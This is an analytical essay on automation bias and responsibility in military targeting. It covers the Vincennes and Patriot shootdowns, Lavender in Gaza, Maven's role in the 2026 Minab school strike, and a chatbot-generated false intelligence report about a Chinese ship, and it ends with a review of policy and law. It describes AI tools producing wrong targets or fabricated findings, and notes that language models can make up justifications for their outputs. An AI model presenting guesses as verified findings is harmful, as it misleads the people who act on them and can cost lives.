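A transponder is a radio device that answers an electronic query with a code. Any aircraft can send a Mode III code, but only military aircraft use Mode II. The Mode II report came from a separate unit at the identification supervisor's station, which briefly showed a Mode II code. Fogarty's team concluded that the supervisor had left the unit set to receive replies from Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. Atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far, so the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The supervisor announced a possible F-14, and most of the control room accepted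 this. One officer jumped up and said that the aircraft might be an airliner, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him.

The reports of a descent are harder to explain. One sailor kept announcing that the aircraft was descending, eventually by shouting, although his screen would have shown it climbing. Three others supported him, but may not have reached that conclusion independently. Fogarty's team traced one supervisor's memory of 7,800 feet to the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, when it was falling into the sea.

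Without the tapes, the crew's account might have been accepted. The Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first described the plane as diving, outside its air corridor and flying at more than 500 miles per hour, all of which was wrong. But the tapes did not record what Rogers and his two senior advisers did at their consoles.

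### Whether Aegis identified an airliner

Kahn and colleagues write in their CSET study of automation bias that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. The West Point paper by Kahn and colleagues repeats the claim and adds that the crew rejected this output.

The official report doesn't support this. In his review of it, Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. Its operators couldn't tell a large aircraft from a small one. The Mode III code didn't show whether the aircraft was military or civilian, since both kinds use it, as Snopes also notes. Iranian military aircraft also sometimes followed commercial routes. An operator first labelled the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy", and another later tagged it as an F-14 on the large display. The data from Aegis were accurate and consistent with an airliner, but a person had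 to draw that conclusion.

The crew seems to have misread the Aegis data, or not read it at all. Fogarty's team suggested that the sailor may have confused altitude with range, which was falling as the aircraft approached. They also suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is convinced of a story unconsciously distorts the data to fit it. That would be a kind of disbelief, but not a considered decision to distrust Aegis. If the crew had made such a decision and overruled a machine that had the right answer, the case would be a clear example of algorithm aversion.

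Rogers's air-warfare adviser passed on reports that the aircraft was descending without checking the console in front of him. He said he had no reason to doubt the people reporting to him. So the crew of the Vincennes mainly placed too much trust in each other, although the identification supervisor also relied too much on one stray instrument reading.

Kahn and colleagues' CSET study also presents the case as proof that people can misjudge a system even when the Navy has trained them to be sceptical of it. But the training manual they quote to illustrate this scepticism dates from 1991, three years after the shootdown, so it is weak evidence of what the crew had learned.

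The reviewers disagreed about whether a correct altitude report would have saved the airliner. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the Aegis data. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that this one piece of information would have been decisive, since a climbing aircraft could still attack. Unlike an inquiry, an experiment could at least partly resolve such a disagreement by giving many crews the same scenario and varying only the altitude report.

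### Who answered for Flight 655

Fogarty found no negligent or culpable conduct by American personnel and recommended no discipline. Crist agreed that Rogers had acted correctly given what he knew, but sent the air-warfare adviser a non-punitive letter of censure for failing to check his information. Crowe recommended withdrawing the letter, and the defence secretary did so. Crowe held Iran principally responsible, and called the airliner's failure to monitor the distress frequency and answer the ship "significantly negligent".

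Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that blame had fallen on the sailors rather than on Aegis. The United States later paid $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting legal liability, according to The Black Vault, a website that publishes declassified documents.

Crowe's criticism of the pilot is hard to reconcile with the US Department of Defense report's own findings. The control tower had not warned the pilot of the battle, and he was probably too busy climbing and talking to air traffic controllers to monitor the distress frequency. Even if he had heard the warnings, he might not have known they were meant for him, because they didn't clearly identify the aircraft. Some of those on the military frequency were addressed to an "Iranian F-14". It is fairer to criticise Iran's decision to let an airliner fly towards a sea battle, but that decision doesn't explain why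 the ship's officers thought the aircraft was diving.

Crist's letter came closer to judging people by what they could have known and controlled. The adviser could have found the aircraft's correct altitude by glancing at his console. But Rogers had also made him responsible for radio reports on both the sea and air battles, and Fogarty's team thought this had reduced his ability to assess the aircraft independently.

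The Navy had contributed as well. The ship's large display couldn't show live altitude and drew the 20-mile-wide airway as a single line. Rogers believed airliners kept to the centre of the airway, so he found it suspicious that this one was three or four miles off centre, although it was well inside the airway. Fogarty recommended reconsidering the altitude display, but nobody was held responsible for the original design. Fogarty also served on the staff of Crist, who commanded the forces under investigation. Internal investigators can get records that outsiders can't, but they are poorly placed to judge their own institution.

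### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is the US Army's system for shooting down missiles and aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its software misclassified friendly aircraft, and people accepted the result.

Early on 23 March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

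According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the first battery's crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The system queried the object's transponder and got no reply. The object met all the classification criteria, so the crew fired in self-defence. The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) puts the time they had to decide at 60 seconds. (Cummings's figure of ten seconds is for vetoing the computer's solution, so the two don't necessarily conflict.)

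FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the Tornado's transponder had probably lost power, although it seemed to the crew to be working. The battery was also in "autonomous mode" because of a problem with its communications equipment. The term means here that the unit was operating on its own, not that the software decided when to fire.

The Defense Science Board (2005) found that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. In their CSET study, Kahn and colleagues add that Army guidance made automatic engagement the default and that critics described the training as rote drills. In some of the incidents, however, Patriot was in a semi-automatic mode, and the person who confirmed the engagement didn't correct the software's mistake.

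The Patriot crew's decision to fire on the Tornado looks like automation bias, and their training probably encouraged it. But the students in Skitka's experiment could have caught their automated aid's errors by looking at accurate gauges, and the crew had no equivalent. A more sceptical crew would still have had only about a minute to decide, with no transponder signal from the aircraft and little outside information.

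Operating Patriot quickly and trusting it would have suited a heavy missile attack. But in 30 days, it engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. It also shot down two of those aircraft. That is only about one per 20,000 sorties, but friendly aircraft made up 18% of these 11 targets.

Given the same numbers, a silent transponder was weak evidence of an enemy. If just one friendly flight in 1,000 had failed to answer, there would have been 41 silent friendly flights, compared with nine enemy missiles. The software therefore had to distinguish friendly aircraft from missiles mainly by how they flew, and its criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad to do this reliably.

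### Who answered for the Patriot deaths

Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the immediate cause of the Tornado's loss was that the battery had misidentified the aircraft while following its rules for self-defence. He added that the loss had no single cause. The UK Ministry of Defence said the battery's crew had complied with those rules. The Defense Science Board's public summary, which covers both shootdowns, doesn't blame any individual.

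These official findings largely spared the nearest operators, although Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone might lead us to expect them to take the blame. This seems fair for the operators of the battery that shot down the Tornado. They knew what the symbol meant and that the transponder hadn't answered, but they couldn't know that it had failed, and they hadn't chosen the classification criteria or their own training.

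The findings are less satisfactory about people other than the operators. The Defense Science Board says that the military transponder system had also performed poorly in many training exercises, and that it was "puzzled" why this had never led to a robust fix. Whoever received the results of those exercises had far more time to act than the operators did, and probably more power to prevent the deaths. The summary lists contributing causes but doesn't identify who received those results, so the families can't learn from it who should have acted on the warnings.

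The Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. This would help only if they also had better information, because on the Vincennes people identified the aircraft and decided to fire, and they still shot down an airliner.

### Stanislav Petrov

In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched several nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm and told his superiors so. He later explained that a real first strike would probably have involved many more missiles. People often cite his decision as proof of the value of human oversight.

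Petrov's one success can't show how reliable such oversight is. An officer who dismissed every alarm would have made the same correct decision that night, but dismissing the alarm would have been disastrous if the attack had been real. To know whether people can tell true alarms from false ones, we would need to know how they respond to many of each. Petrov is also famous because he was right, so his case can't show how often others were wrong.

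### How far the older systems resemble current AI

Aegis and Patriot could sort aircraft using human-written rules about features such as speed, location and transponder replies. After the Tornado was lost, investigators could examine the criteria and conclude that they were too broad. If an image-recognition model mistakes a bus for a launcher, there may be no such rule to find. A language model may not repeat its mistake when investigators ask again.

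The human side of these cases applies more directly to current AI. A crew using newer software can still be short of time, be cut off from other units, be trained to accept the machine's output, or face far more friendly or civilian objects than enemy ones. These problems do not depend on whether engineers wrote the software's rules or a model learned them from data.

In the Vincennes case, Aegis had the correct altitude, but a sailor reported a false one. This problem could be worse if an army used a language model instead of a sailor to summarise sensor data, because a false summary might sound much calmer than the sailor did. Investigators could discover the error only if the army had kept the original data as well as the summary.

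## Reports on AI-assisted targeting and intelligence in Gaza and Iran

Most of the evidence on AI-assisted targeting and intelligence in Gaza and Iran comes from journalists quoting unnamed officers and officials. The public has no record to check these accounts against, whereas Fogarty's investigators could compare the Vincennes crew's memories with the ship's data tapes. Commentators have also drawn conclusions that go beyond what the officers and officials said.

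### Lavender

In April 2024, the Israeli sister publications +972 Magazine and Local Call published an article by Yuval Abraham about Lavender, a system for finding suspected militants in Gaza. According to the Lieber Institute at West Point, Lavender reportedly learned from labelled data what known Hamas members had in common, searched the wider population for similar patterns, and gave each Palestinian a score from 1 to 100 for the probability of belonging to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It also reportedly supplied suspects' phone numbers and home addresses. A second system, Where's Daddy, reportedly tracked the people Lavender had flagged and showed when they returned home to their families.

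Longreads (2024) reproduces the article's central claims. Early in the war, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without having to find out why it had marked someone or look at the raw intelligence. According to one source, officers normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure the target was a man. The army knew that Lavender made what the army regarded as errors in about 10% of cases. A copy of the article in the AI Incident Database adds that Lavender sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to militant groups, or none.

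The 10% is probably the share of marked people who were marked by mistake, which would mean 1,000 mistakes in every 10,000 names. If it were the share of all non-militants who were marked, mistakes would make up far more of the list, because non-militants greatly outnumber militants. An opinion article reposted by Formosa Deportiva also treats the figure as a share of the people marked, but it wrongly says the Israeli military "conceded" the figure, which comes from Abraham's unnamed sources.

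Israel disputes this account. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes the army's reply that Lavender "is not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". The Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan also call such tools a very preliminary part of targeting, and say that legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers later examine the recommendations in a "target room". The NZ Herald describes a similar procedure for the Gospel, which suggests the locations of tunnels, rockets and other military targets. An intelligence analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer adds those that pass to a target bank.

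The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. An army can formally require a second review and still expect an officer to finish it in 20 seconds. The army doesn't appear to deny that it uses digital tools to produce targets on a large scale, so the dispute is mainly about what happened after Lavender produced a name. Logs of how long officers kept each file open and how many names they rejected could settle much of it. If about one name in ten was wrong and reviewers rejected almost none, the review was failing, regardless of how the army described the list.

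### Haste and thresholds in Gaza

One officer quoted in the article on Formosa Deportiva said that he reviewed dozens of targets a day at 20 seconds each. Sixty such reviews take 20 minutes, so unless other work filled his shift, he could have spent longer on each name. He seems to have kept the reviews short more because his superiors wanted it than because he had too many targets, which suggests that their expectations were a bigger failure than the speed itself. He said he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

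His superiors also made choices that a slower review would not have changed. +972 Magazine's follow-up, *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, reports that officials significantly lowered the criteria for which targets the army could kill at home and raised the number of civilians it could kill in each strike, in some cases to hundreds for one senior target. TRT World, relaying testimony to +972 and Local Call, reports that commanders demanded a continuous stream of targets and that the limits on civilian deaths kept changing. Three sources said that the army used only unguided bombs against junior operatives, to save more expensive weapons.

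None of these reports measures whether the civilian casualty thresholds did more harm than the hasty review of targets, but a rough calculation suggests that they could have. Suppose an army bombs 100 people in their homes on Lavender's advice. Ten of them are not militants, and each strike kills five civilians besides its target, so 510 civilians die. A perfect review would prevent the ten mistaken strikes and save 60 civilians. The other 450 would still die, because the army had decided in advance that their deaths were acceptable. If the army kept its poor review but attacked people away from home, and this spared four in five of the bystanders, the change would save 400 civilians.

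The real numbers are unknown. A higher error rate would make the review matter more. For example, if half the targets were not militants, a perfect review would save 300 of 550 civilians.

Someone also had to choose the score at which a person became a target. A lower cut-off produces more names and, if the scores are at all accurate, a larger share of wrong ones. An officer looking at one name on a screen can't see that share, but the commander who chose the cut-off could have asked for it.

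This shifts much of the responsibility to the reviewing officer's superiors. He could only approve or reject each name, while they chose the cut-off, the permitted number of civilian deaths, the type of bomb and the standard of review. They also had more time and authority than he did. Their limits on civilian deaths did not result from misjudging the software's reliability, so a more accurate Lavender would not have changed them. The officer still bears some responsibility, because if he knew that about one name in ten was wrong and that he was barely checking them, he knew enough to object.

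The reports contain little sign that officers regarded Lavender as a moral agent. One soldier said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had just lost a friend. That is a claim about reliability, and it might be true. He added, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." This sounds like Cummings's moral buffer, but it is only one soldier's remark, and he doesn't say that the machine was guilty of anything.

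RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that the army used its AI tools more for speed than for accuracy. The NZ Herald quotes a former military leader who said that image recognition had cut a week's work to 30 minutes. The testimony about commanders' demands suggests that the army mostly used the time it saved to find more targets rather than to do more checking.

### Maven in the opening attack on Iran

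The United States attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Air Force Times, citing The Washington Post, reports that targeting software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in that time. War on the Rocks, a defence commentary site, says that Maven ran Anthropic's Claude and helped generate and prioritise targets. The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026) reports that the attack began within hours of President Trump announcing that the government would stop using Anthropic's tools.

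Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School* reports that Admiral Cooper of Central Command (Centcom) has acknowledged the use of "a variety of advanced AI tools" and said that humans approved the strikes. This is official confirmation that AI assisted the campaign, but it does not establish what AI contributed to any particular strike.

War on the Rocks also calculates that 1,000 strikes in a day leave about 86 seconds for each targeting decision. This figure comes from dividing the day by the number of strikes, not from measuring review time. If 50 teams worked in parallel, each would have 72 minutes per strike, and planners had drawn up recommended targets before the war began. The figure is a useful warning about the campaign's pace, but it isn't comparable to the 20 seconds reported for Lavender, which came from someone describing the actual work.

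### The school in Minab

On the first day, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It relies on anonymous officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry.

Weapons analysts identified fragments from the site of the Minab school strike as parts of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not possess, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Commercial satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided the school from a neighbouring military base by 2017. By 2018 the school had brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings.

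Sources differ on the death toll. Bloomberg gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor gave a final count of 156 in early April: 120 students, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child. Iranian state media later gave 168, in Press TV's *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026). Particle.news gives 175 to 180, and *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) gives nearly 200. The prosecutor's count is the most useful because it breaks down who the dead were. It lists 73 boys and 47 girls among the students, which conflicts with the statement on Particle.news that most of the dead were girls.

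The site had once been part of a military compound, and the error began in the main targeting database, which still listed it as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. An American analyst noticed changes to the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to that database. Air Force Times reports, citing CNN's sources, that Centcom made its targeting coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

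The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times finding that targeting officials used satellite imagery about seven years old, which did not show the school. This is hard to explain, because imagery of that age would date from around 2019, when commercial pictures had already shown the walls and the pitch. The military's images may have been older than reported or too poor to show the changes, or someone may have looked at the school and not recognised it. The explanation matters because it determines whether analysts needed better imagery or needed to look more carefully at what they had.

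Planners entered the site into Maven under its old label, along with other possible targets, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. In earlier conflicts, staff had taken hours to prepare such target lists. People involved in the inquiry said Maven reduced much of this work to several minutes.

The officials also told Bloomberg that some Centcom personnel relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for the quality of the data or for spotting weak intelligence, and that there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts agreed that the government was primarily responsible for the data, but said that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract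 describes them.

If the officials are right, the staff overtrusted Maven in an unusual way. They were mistaken about which task the software performed, so a test of its accuracy might not have corrected their overtrust. They apparently took the absence of a warning as a sign that the data were sound. This resembles an error of omission, except that the system was apparently not able to produce such a warning.

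Whether the staff were to blame depends on what anyone had told them. Former senior officers now work for Palantir, some of them at Centcom's headquarters, where they keep the software running. They are close to what Müller and colleagues call integrators. If these former officers or Centcom's trainers knew that staff expected Maven to catch old data and didn't correct them, much of the fault lies with those who knew. If the staff ignored clear instructions, more of the fault is their own.

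The officials blame human decisions as well as software. The order for an overwhelming first attack had shortened the time for finalising targets. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also dismantled most of the units that worked to reduce civilian harm, and Centcom's team had gone from ten people to one. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes the programme behind these units, which began in 2022 and called for real-time mapping of where civilians were. Nobody from the remaining team reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because of a decision to leave the team out of planning. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory. The officials couldn't say whether one would have raised doubts about the site, though mapping a target's civilian surroundings seems a good way to identify a school.

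Most of the other checks could easily have repeated the first mistake. A lawyer or commander who relied on the database entry would have seen a Revolutionary Guard facility, which is a lawful target. The launch crew of a long-range cruise missile can't see the building. Only a recent image, the 2019 note or some other fresh source would have helped, and recent images were on sale to the public.

In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported a different emphasis from former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. Any blame must fall on people and institutions, but relying on software may still have been one of the causes, so the title's choice between humans and AI is unnecessary. Later retellings overstate the role of AI. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* opens by saying that "the US relied heavily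 on artificial intelligence", but the officials had said that *some* Centcom personnel relied on it too much.

The use of Claude in the campaign does not show that Claude selected the school. The old label is enough to explain how the site became a candidate, and staff working with paper folders could have made the same error. But Maven may have removed the hours in which somebody might have noticed the error.

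### Official findings on Minab

The only published official findings come from the United Nations. In September 2026, its fact-finding mission on Iran reported reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. It said the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and that the failure "went beyond negligence". "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and Hindustan Times notes that the report is not binding. The White House dismissed the report. The finding on verification is still persuasive, because anyone could easily have obtained an image of the football pitch.

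The Pentagon began its own investigation in March, and officials say it has been nearly complete for months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the results until after the elections. The Pentagon said only that the investigation was continuing. The causes had still not been officially stated on 22 November, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian report that drew on The Atlantic. Draft clauses in Congress would force the Pentagon to hand over the findings, but the defence bill was still being negotiated in early December, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*.

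Until the report appears, the claim that over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike rests on what a few unnamed officials say the inquiry found. They had direct access to the inquiry, so they are better placed to know than most people commenting on the strike. But outsiders can't check how many people relied on Maven, or how much weight the inquiry gives this reliance compared with the old data and the lost staff.

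The inquiry also has to deal with scattered knowledge. One analyst had recorded the changes at the site, yet the officers who planned the strike may honestly have believed it was a military facility. On Erskine's account, a defence department is a moral agent in its own right, and it is fair to expect such an agent to connect what its members know. The officers' ignorance may excuse them, but it is a poor excuse for the institution, which had kept the analyst's note where they couldn't find it.

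### The changes to Maven

Bloomberg reported in September that Palantir had added functions to Maven after the strike. According to a person familiar with the matter, the functions recheck the underlying intelligence for anything that would disqualify a target, and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The person said the functions had already caught some anomalies.

This is close to what Jovchevski and colleagues call a rebutting defeater, because it shows the user contrary evidence. It could have prevented the strike if Maven had had access to the 2019 note or a newer image. If the note had remained in a separate system, the new check might have found nothing wrong. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* treats the unconnected systems as one of the two central failures. On the published evidence, connecting them seems at least as important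 as the new software.

The phrase "some anomalies" also gives little reason for confidence. A buyer would want to know how many outdated entries the check misses and how many good ones it flags by mistake. One way to measure this might be to plant old records among current ones and count the errors. Staff who used to expect Maven to catch stale data without good reason now have some reason to expect it, and may become even less likely to look for themselves. Before the strike, Palantir could say that finding deficient intelligence was not its job, but that is harder to say about a function it built for that purpose.

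### The report on a Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN on 18 September 2026, describes the third case. That spring, an intelligence report circulated in the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The case involved no strike, and no deaths have been reported.

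According to Ynetnews's summary of CNN's account, an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the material on board. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an official intelligence report, and circulated it. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air when officials took a closer look at the report. They found that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong.

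All of this comes from unnamed sources, four of whom described the preparations. The Pentagon and the special operations headquarters in Hawaii, where the manifest information originated, did not respond to CNN. CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The chatbot's use of classified databases suggests a government tool, unless the analyst entered the material by hand. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* quotes a former senior official who told CNN that the internal tools are mostly copies of the commercial ones, so the difference may not matter much. One source said that the report "almost started a war", a judgement about what China would have done if Americans had boarded the ship.

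Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, says that the episode "would appear to be a textbook example" of automation bias. He also says that the public doesn't know exactly how the analyst used AI or how the error came to light. Without knowing how the analyst used AI, it is premature to apply the label even to the analyst. It would be automation bias if the analyst never opened an available manifest, or read it, doubted the chatbot and deferred to it anyway. But if the manifest listed an obscure part number and the analyst had no other way to identify it, the fault was presenting a guess as a finding. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer whom Keating interviewed, says that bad intelligence officers always failed to question where their information came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of the sources.

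The label fits the report's readers even less well. They apparently learned that AI had been involved only when they examined the report, shortly before the operation. Until then, they thought they were reading a colleague's work, so they couldn't have been deferring to a machine. Their mistake was closer to that of Rogers's air-warfare adviser on the Vincennes, who had no reason to doubt the people reporting to him.

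Their trust may even have been reasonable, since people who have read hundreds of reports in a standard format learn roughly how far to rely on them. If analysts start using a chatbot for part of the work, the error rate may change while the format stays the same, and nobody has told the readers to adjust. The second use of AI therefore did harm even if it added no false statements, because it made a chatbot's answer look like a finished assessment.

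A course on automation bias might have helped the analyst but would have done little for the officers preparing to board the ship. They needed a note on the report stating that a chatbot had identified the cargo and whether anyone had checked its answer against the manifest. CNN's sources said there was no single standard for verifying AI-generated information before operational use, so part of the responsibility again lies with people above the analyst.

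If the late check happened because the military always re-examines the intelligence before boarding a foreign ship, the procedure worked, though with little time to spare. But if it happened only because one officer had a doubt, the next false report may not be caught. One source told CNN that this was not the only such error.

### Comparing the three cases

| | Who erred, on the published accounts | Who could have checked | What is still secret or unknown |
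| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lavender | Officers who approved names they hardly examined; commanders who set the standard of review and the limits on civilian deaths | The reviewing officers; senior officers and lawyers in the "target room" | How many names reviewers rejected; what the army counted as an error |
| Minab | Those who left the old label in the database; staff who expected Maven to catch it; leaders who cut the civilian-protection teams | Anyone in the process with a recent image or access to the 2019 note | The Pentagon's report; who approved the target and what they saw |
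| Chinese ship | The analyst who circulated the chatbot's answer | The analyst; any reader who asked how the cargo had been identified | The real cargo; which chatbot it was; why officials looked again |

A better check would have helped most at Minab, where the evidence against the strike was clear and easy to get. In Gaza, it would have spared some of the people Lavender had wrongly marked, but not the families of those it had marked correctly. The officers reading the report about the Chinese ship could have asked a simple question, but nothing in the report suggested they needed to.

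These cases also became public because something went wrong. Nobody outside the Pentagon can say how many of the other targets on the first day in Iran had outdated labels, or how many bad nominations Maven's users caught.

Some of the missing facts may not be recorded anywhere. Hehir, who campaigns for limits on such weapons, reports that the Pentagon, when asked about civilian deaths in strikes in Iraq in 2024, replied that it was not possible to determine whether AI had been used. If that is true, even honest investigators with full access could not determine whether an officer in those strikes had relied on AI.

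## Rules and procedures for matching responsibility to what people could know and control

If an army can't determine whether an officer used AI, it can't judge fairly whether he relied on it too much. Rules can help by specifying, before any strike, who must test a system, who must tell users about its limits, and what staff must record. Existing rules do this much better for weapons than for the software that helps people choose targets.

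### What American policy and the Political Declaration require

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association points out that the directive doesn't clarify what "appropriate" means.

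Other parts of the directive are more concrete. Testers must try a weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts to it. The armed services must teach operators and commanders its limitations, and regional commanders must use it in ways consistent with its testing. Officials must also watch for changes in the operational environment that call for new tests. An army that followed these rules would have to check whether the old test results still applied before moving a system from a desert to a city.

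The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", so it doesn't cover most decision-support software. But it does cover weapons that only point out possible targets to an operator. Its rules on testing and training therefore apply when the sight on an armoured vehicle draws a box around a suspected launcher, but not when software at headquarters draws the same box, although either box may lead someone to fire. A lawyer could argue that the software behind Maven becomes part of a weapon system when it sends an approved target straight to a weapon, but the directive leaves this unclear.

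Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend the directive to decision support. Under their proposal, the Pentagon would name one accountable person for each engagement in which AI generates targets, keep logs and readable traces of the software's reasoning, and review the software's legality as it would a weapon's. Naming one person stops everyone from shifting blame to someone else. It could also create a moral crumple zone if the army names a junior officer who can't see the test results or postpone a strike. The reasoning traces are less promising, because language models can make up justifications. Rosen and Anderson-Samways ask for traces that accurately show how the system reached its output, but a buyer would have to test for that.

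The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in 2023, covers military AI in general, including software that generates recommendations. States that endorse it pledge to train the people who use these systems, and those who approve their use, to understand what the systems can and can't do and to "mitigate the risk of automation bias". They also pledge to define each system's uses clearly and to test it for those uses.

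The declaration sensibly includes the people who approve a system, because a general who authorises software for a new city can do more harm than an analyst who accepts one bad label. But it isn't legally binding, and it doesn't specify how much training is enough, so a ministry could claim to comply after a one-hour slide presentation. The best-tested lesson on automation bias reduced only one of two types of error, so a ministry should have to show how many planted errors its staff catch after the course.

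American policy has since put more weight on speed. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, set out a new AI strategy. The strategy is one of three memoranda that make up what Holland & Knight's law-firm briefing *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) calls an "AI-first" agenda at wartime speed. According to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, a new Barrier Removal Board may waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI. Because Directive 3000.09 is a policy, the board could apparently waive parts of it, but it cannot waive the law of war.

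Defense One (2026) reports that the strategy also requires the department's AI contracts to permit "any lawful use". A supplier that accepts this term gives up much of its say over where the army uses its software, so some of the responsibility moves to the department. The supplier can still warn the army that nobody has tested the software in cities. The strategy's section on responsible AI promises to replace "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism". It mostly concerns ideological bias in models, which has little to do with whether a targeting label is right.

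One part of the strategy, an order for officials to remove obstacles to sharing data within the department, could make targeting safer. Such an obstacle kept the 2019 note about the Minab school out of the main targeting database.

### The United Nations talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the treaty's expert group reached consensus in 2026 on elements of a possible set of rules but left open whether the rules would be legally binding.

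The treaty's Review Conference didn't settle this either. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that it ended in Geneva on 21 November with a mandate for the experts to develop an instrument within two years and to recommend whether it should be binding. The conference chose the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to the president's account in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the treaty's members decide by consensus, and Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* lists the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had backed a call for negotiations at the UN General Assembly a month earlier.

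Even a strict treaty would probably not cover most decision support, because the talks concern only autonomous weapons. A country could comply fully with such a treaty and still have its officers approve each name in 20 seconds.

The legal scholars Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey noticed this gap early. In *The 'Need' for Speed* (2024), they advised against adding decision support to the expert group's work, because this might slow the work down, and proposed that the General Assembly's disarmament committee take it up. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for a process to develop common good practice on testing, legal review, auditing and review after an action. Armies could adopt such practices without waiting for a treaty, which seems more realistic given the pace of the Geneva talks.

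### How the law judges someone who relied on software

The law of war applies to attacks planned with AI whether or not anyone agrees on new rules. Four of its tests are relevant to relying on software.

**Precautions in attack.** People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Bo and Dorsey treat this duty as customary law, so it applies whether or not a state has ratified the treaty that contains it. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* explains that "feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including the information, time and equipment available, and that the duty is the same whatever tools an army uses.

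Whether a short deadline excuses a limited check depends largely on who set the deadline. An enemy rocket crew about to fire forces a quick decision, but if headquarters allows only three minutes to check a building that has stood in the same place for years, it can't then claim that a longer check was impossible. The duty to check applies to planners as well as the person who gives the final approval.

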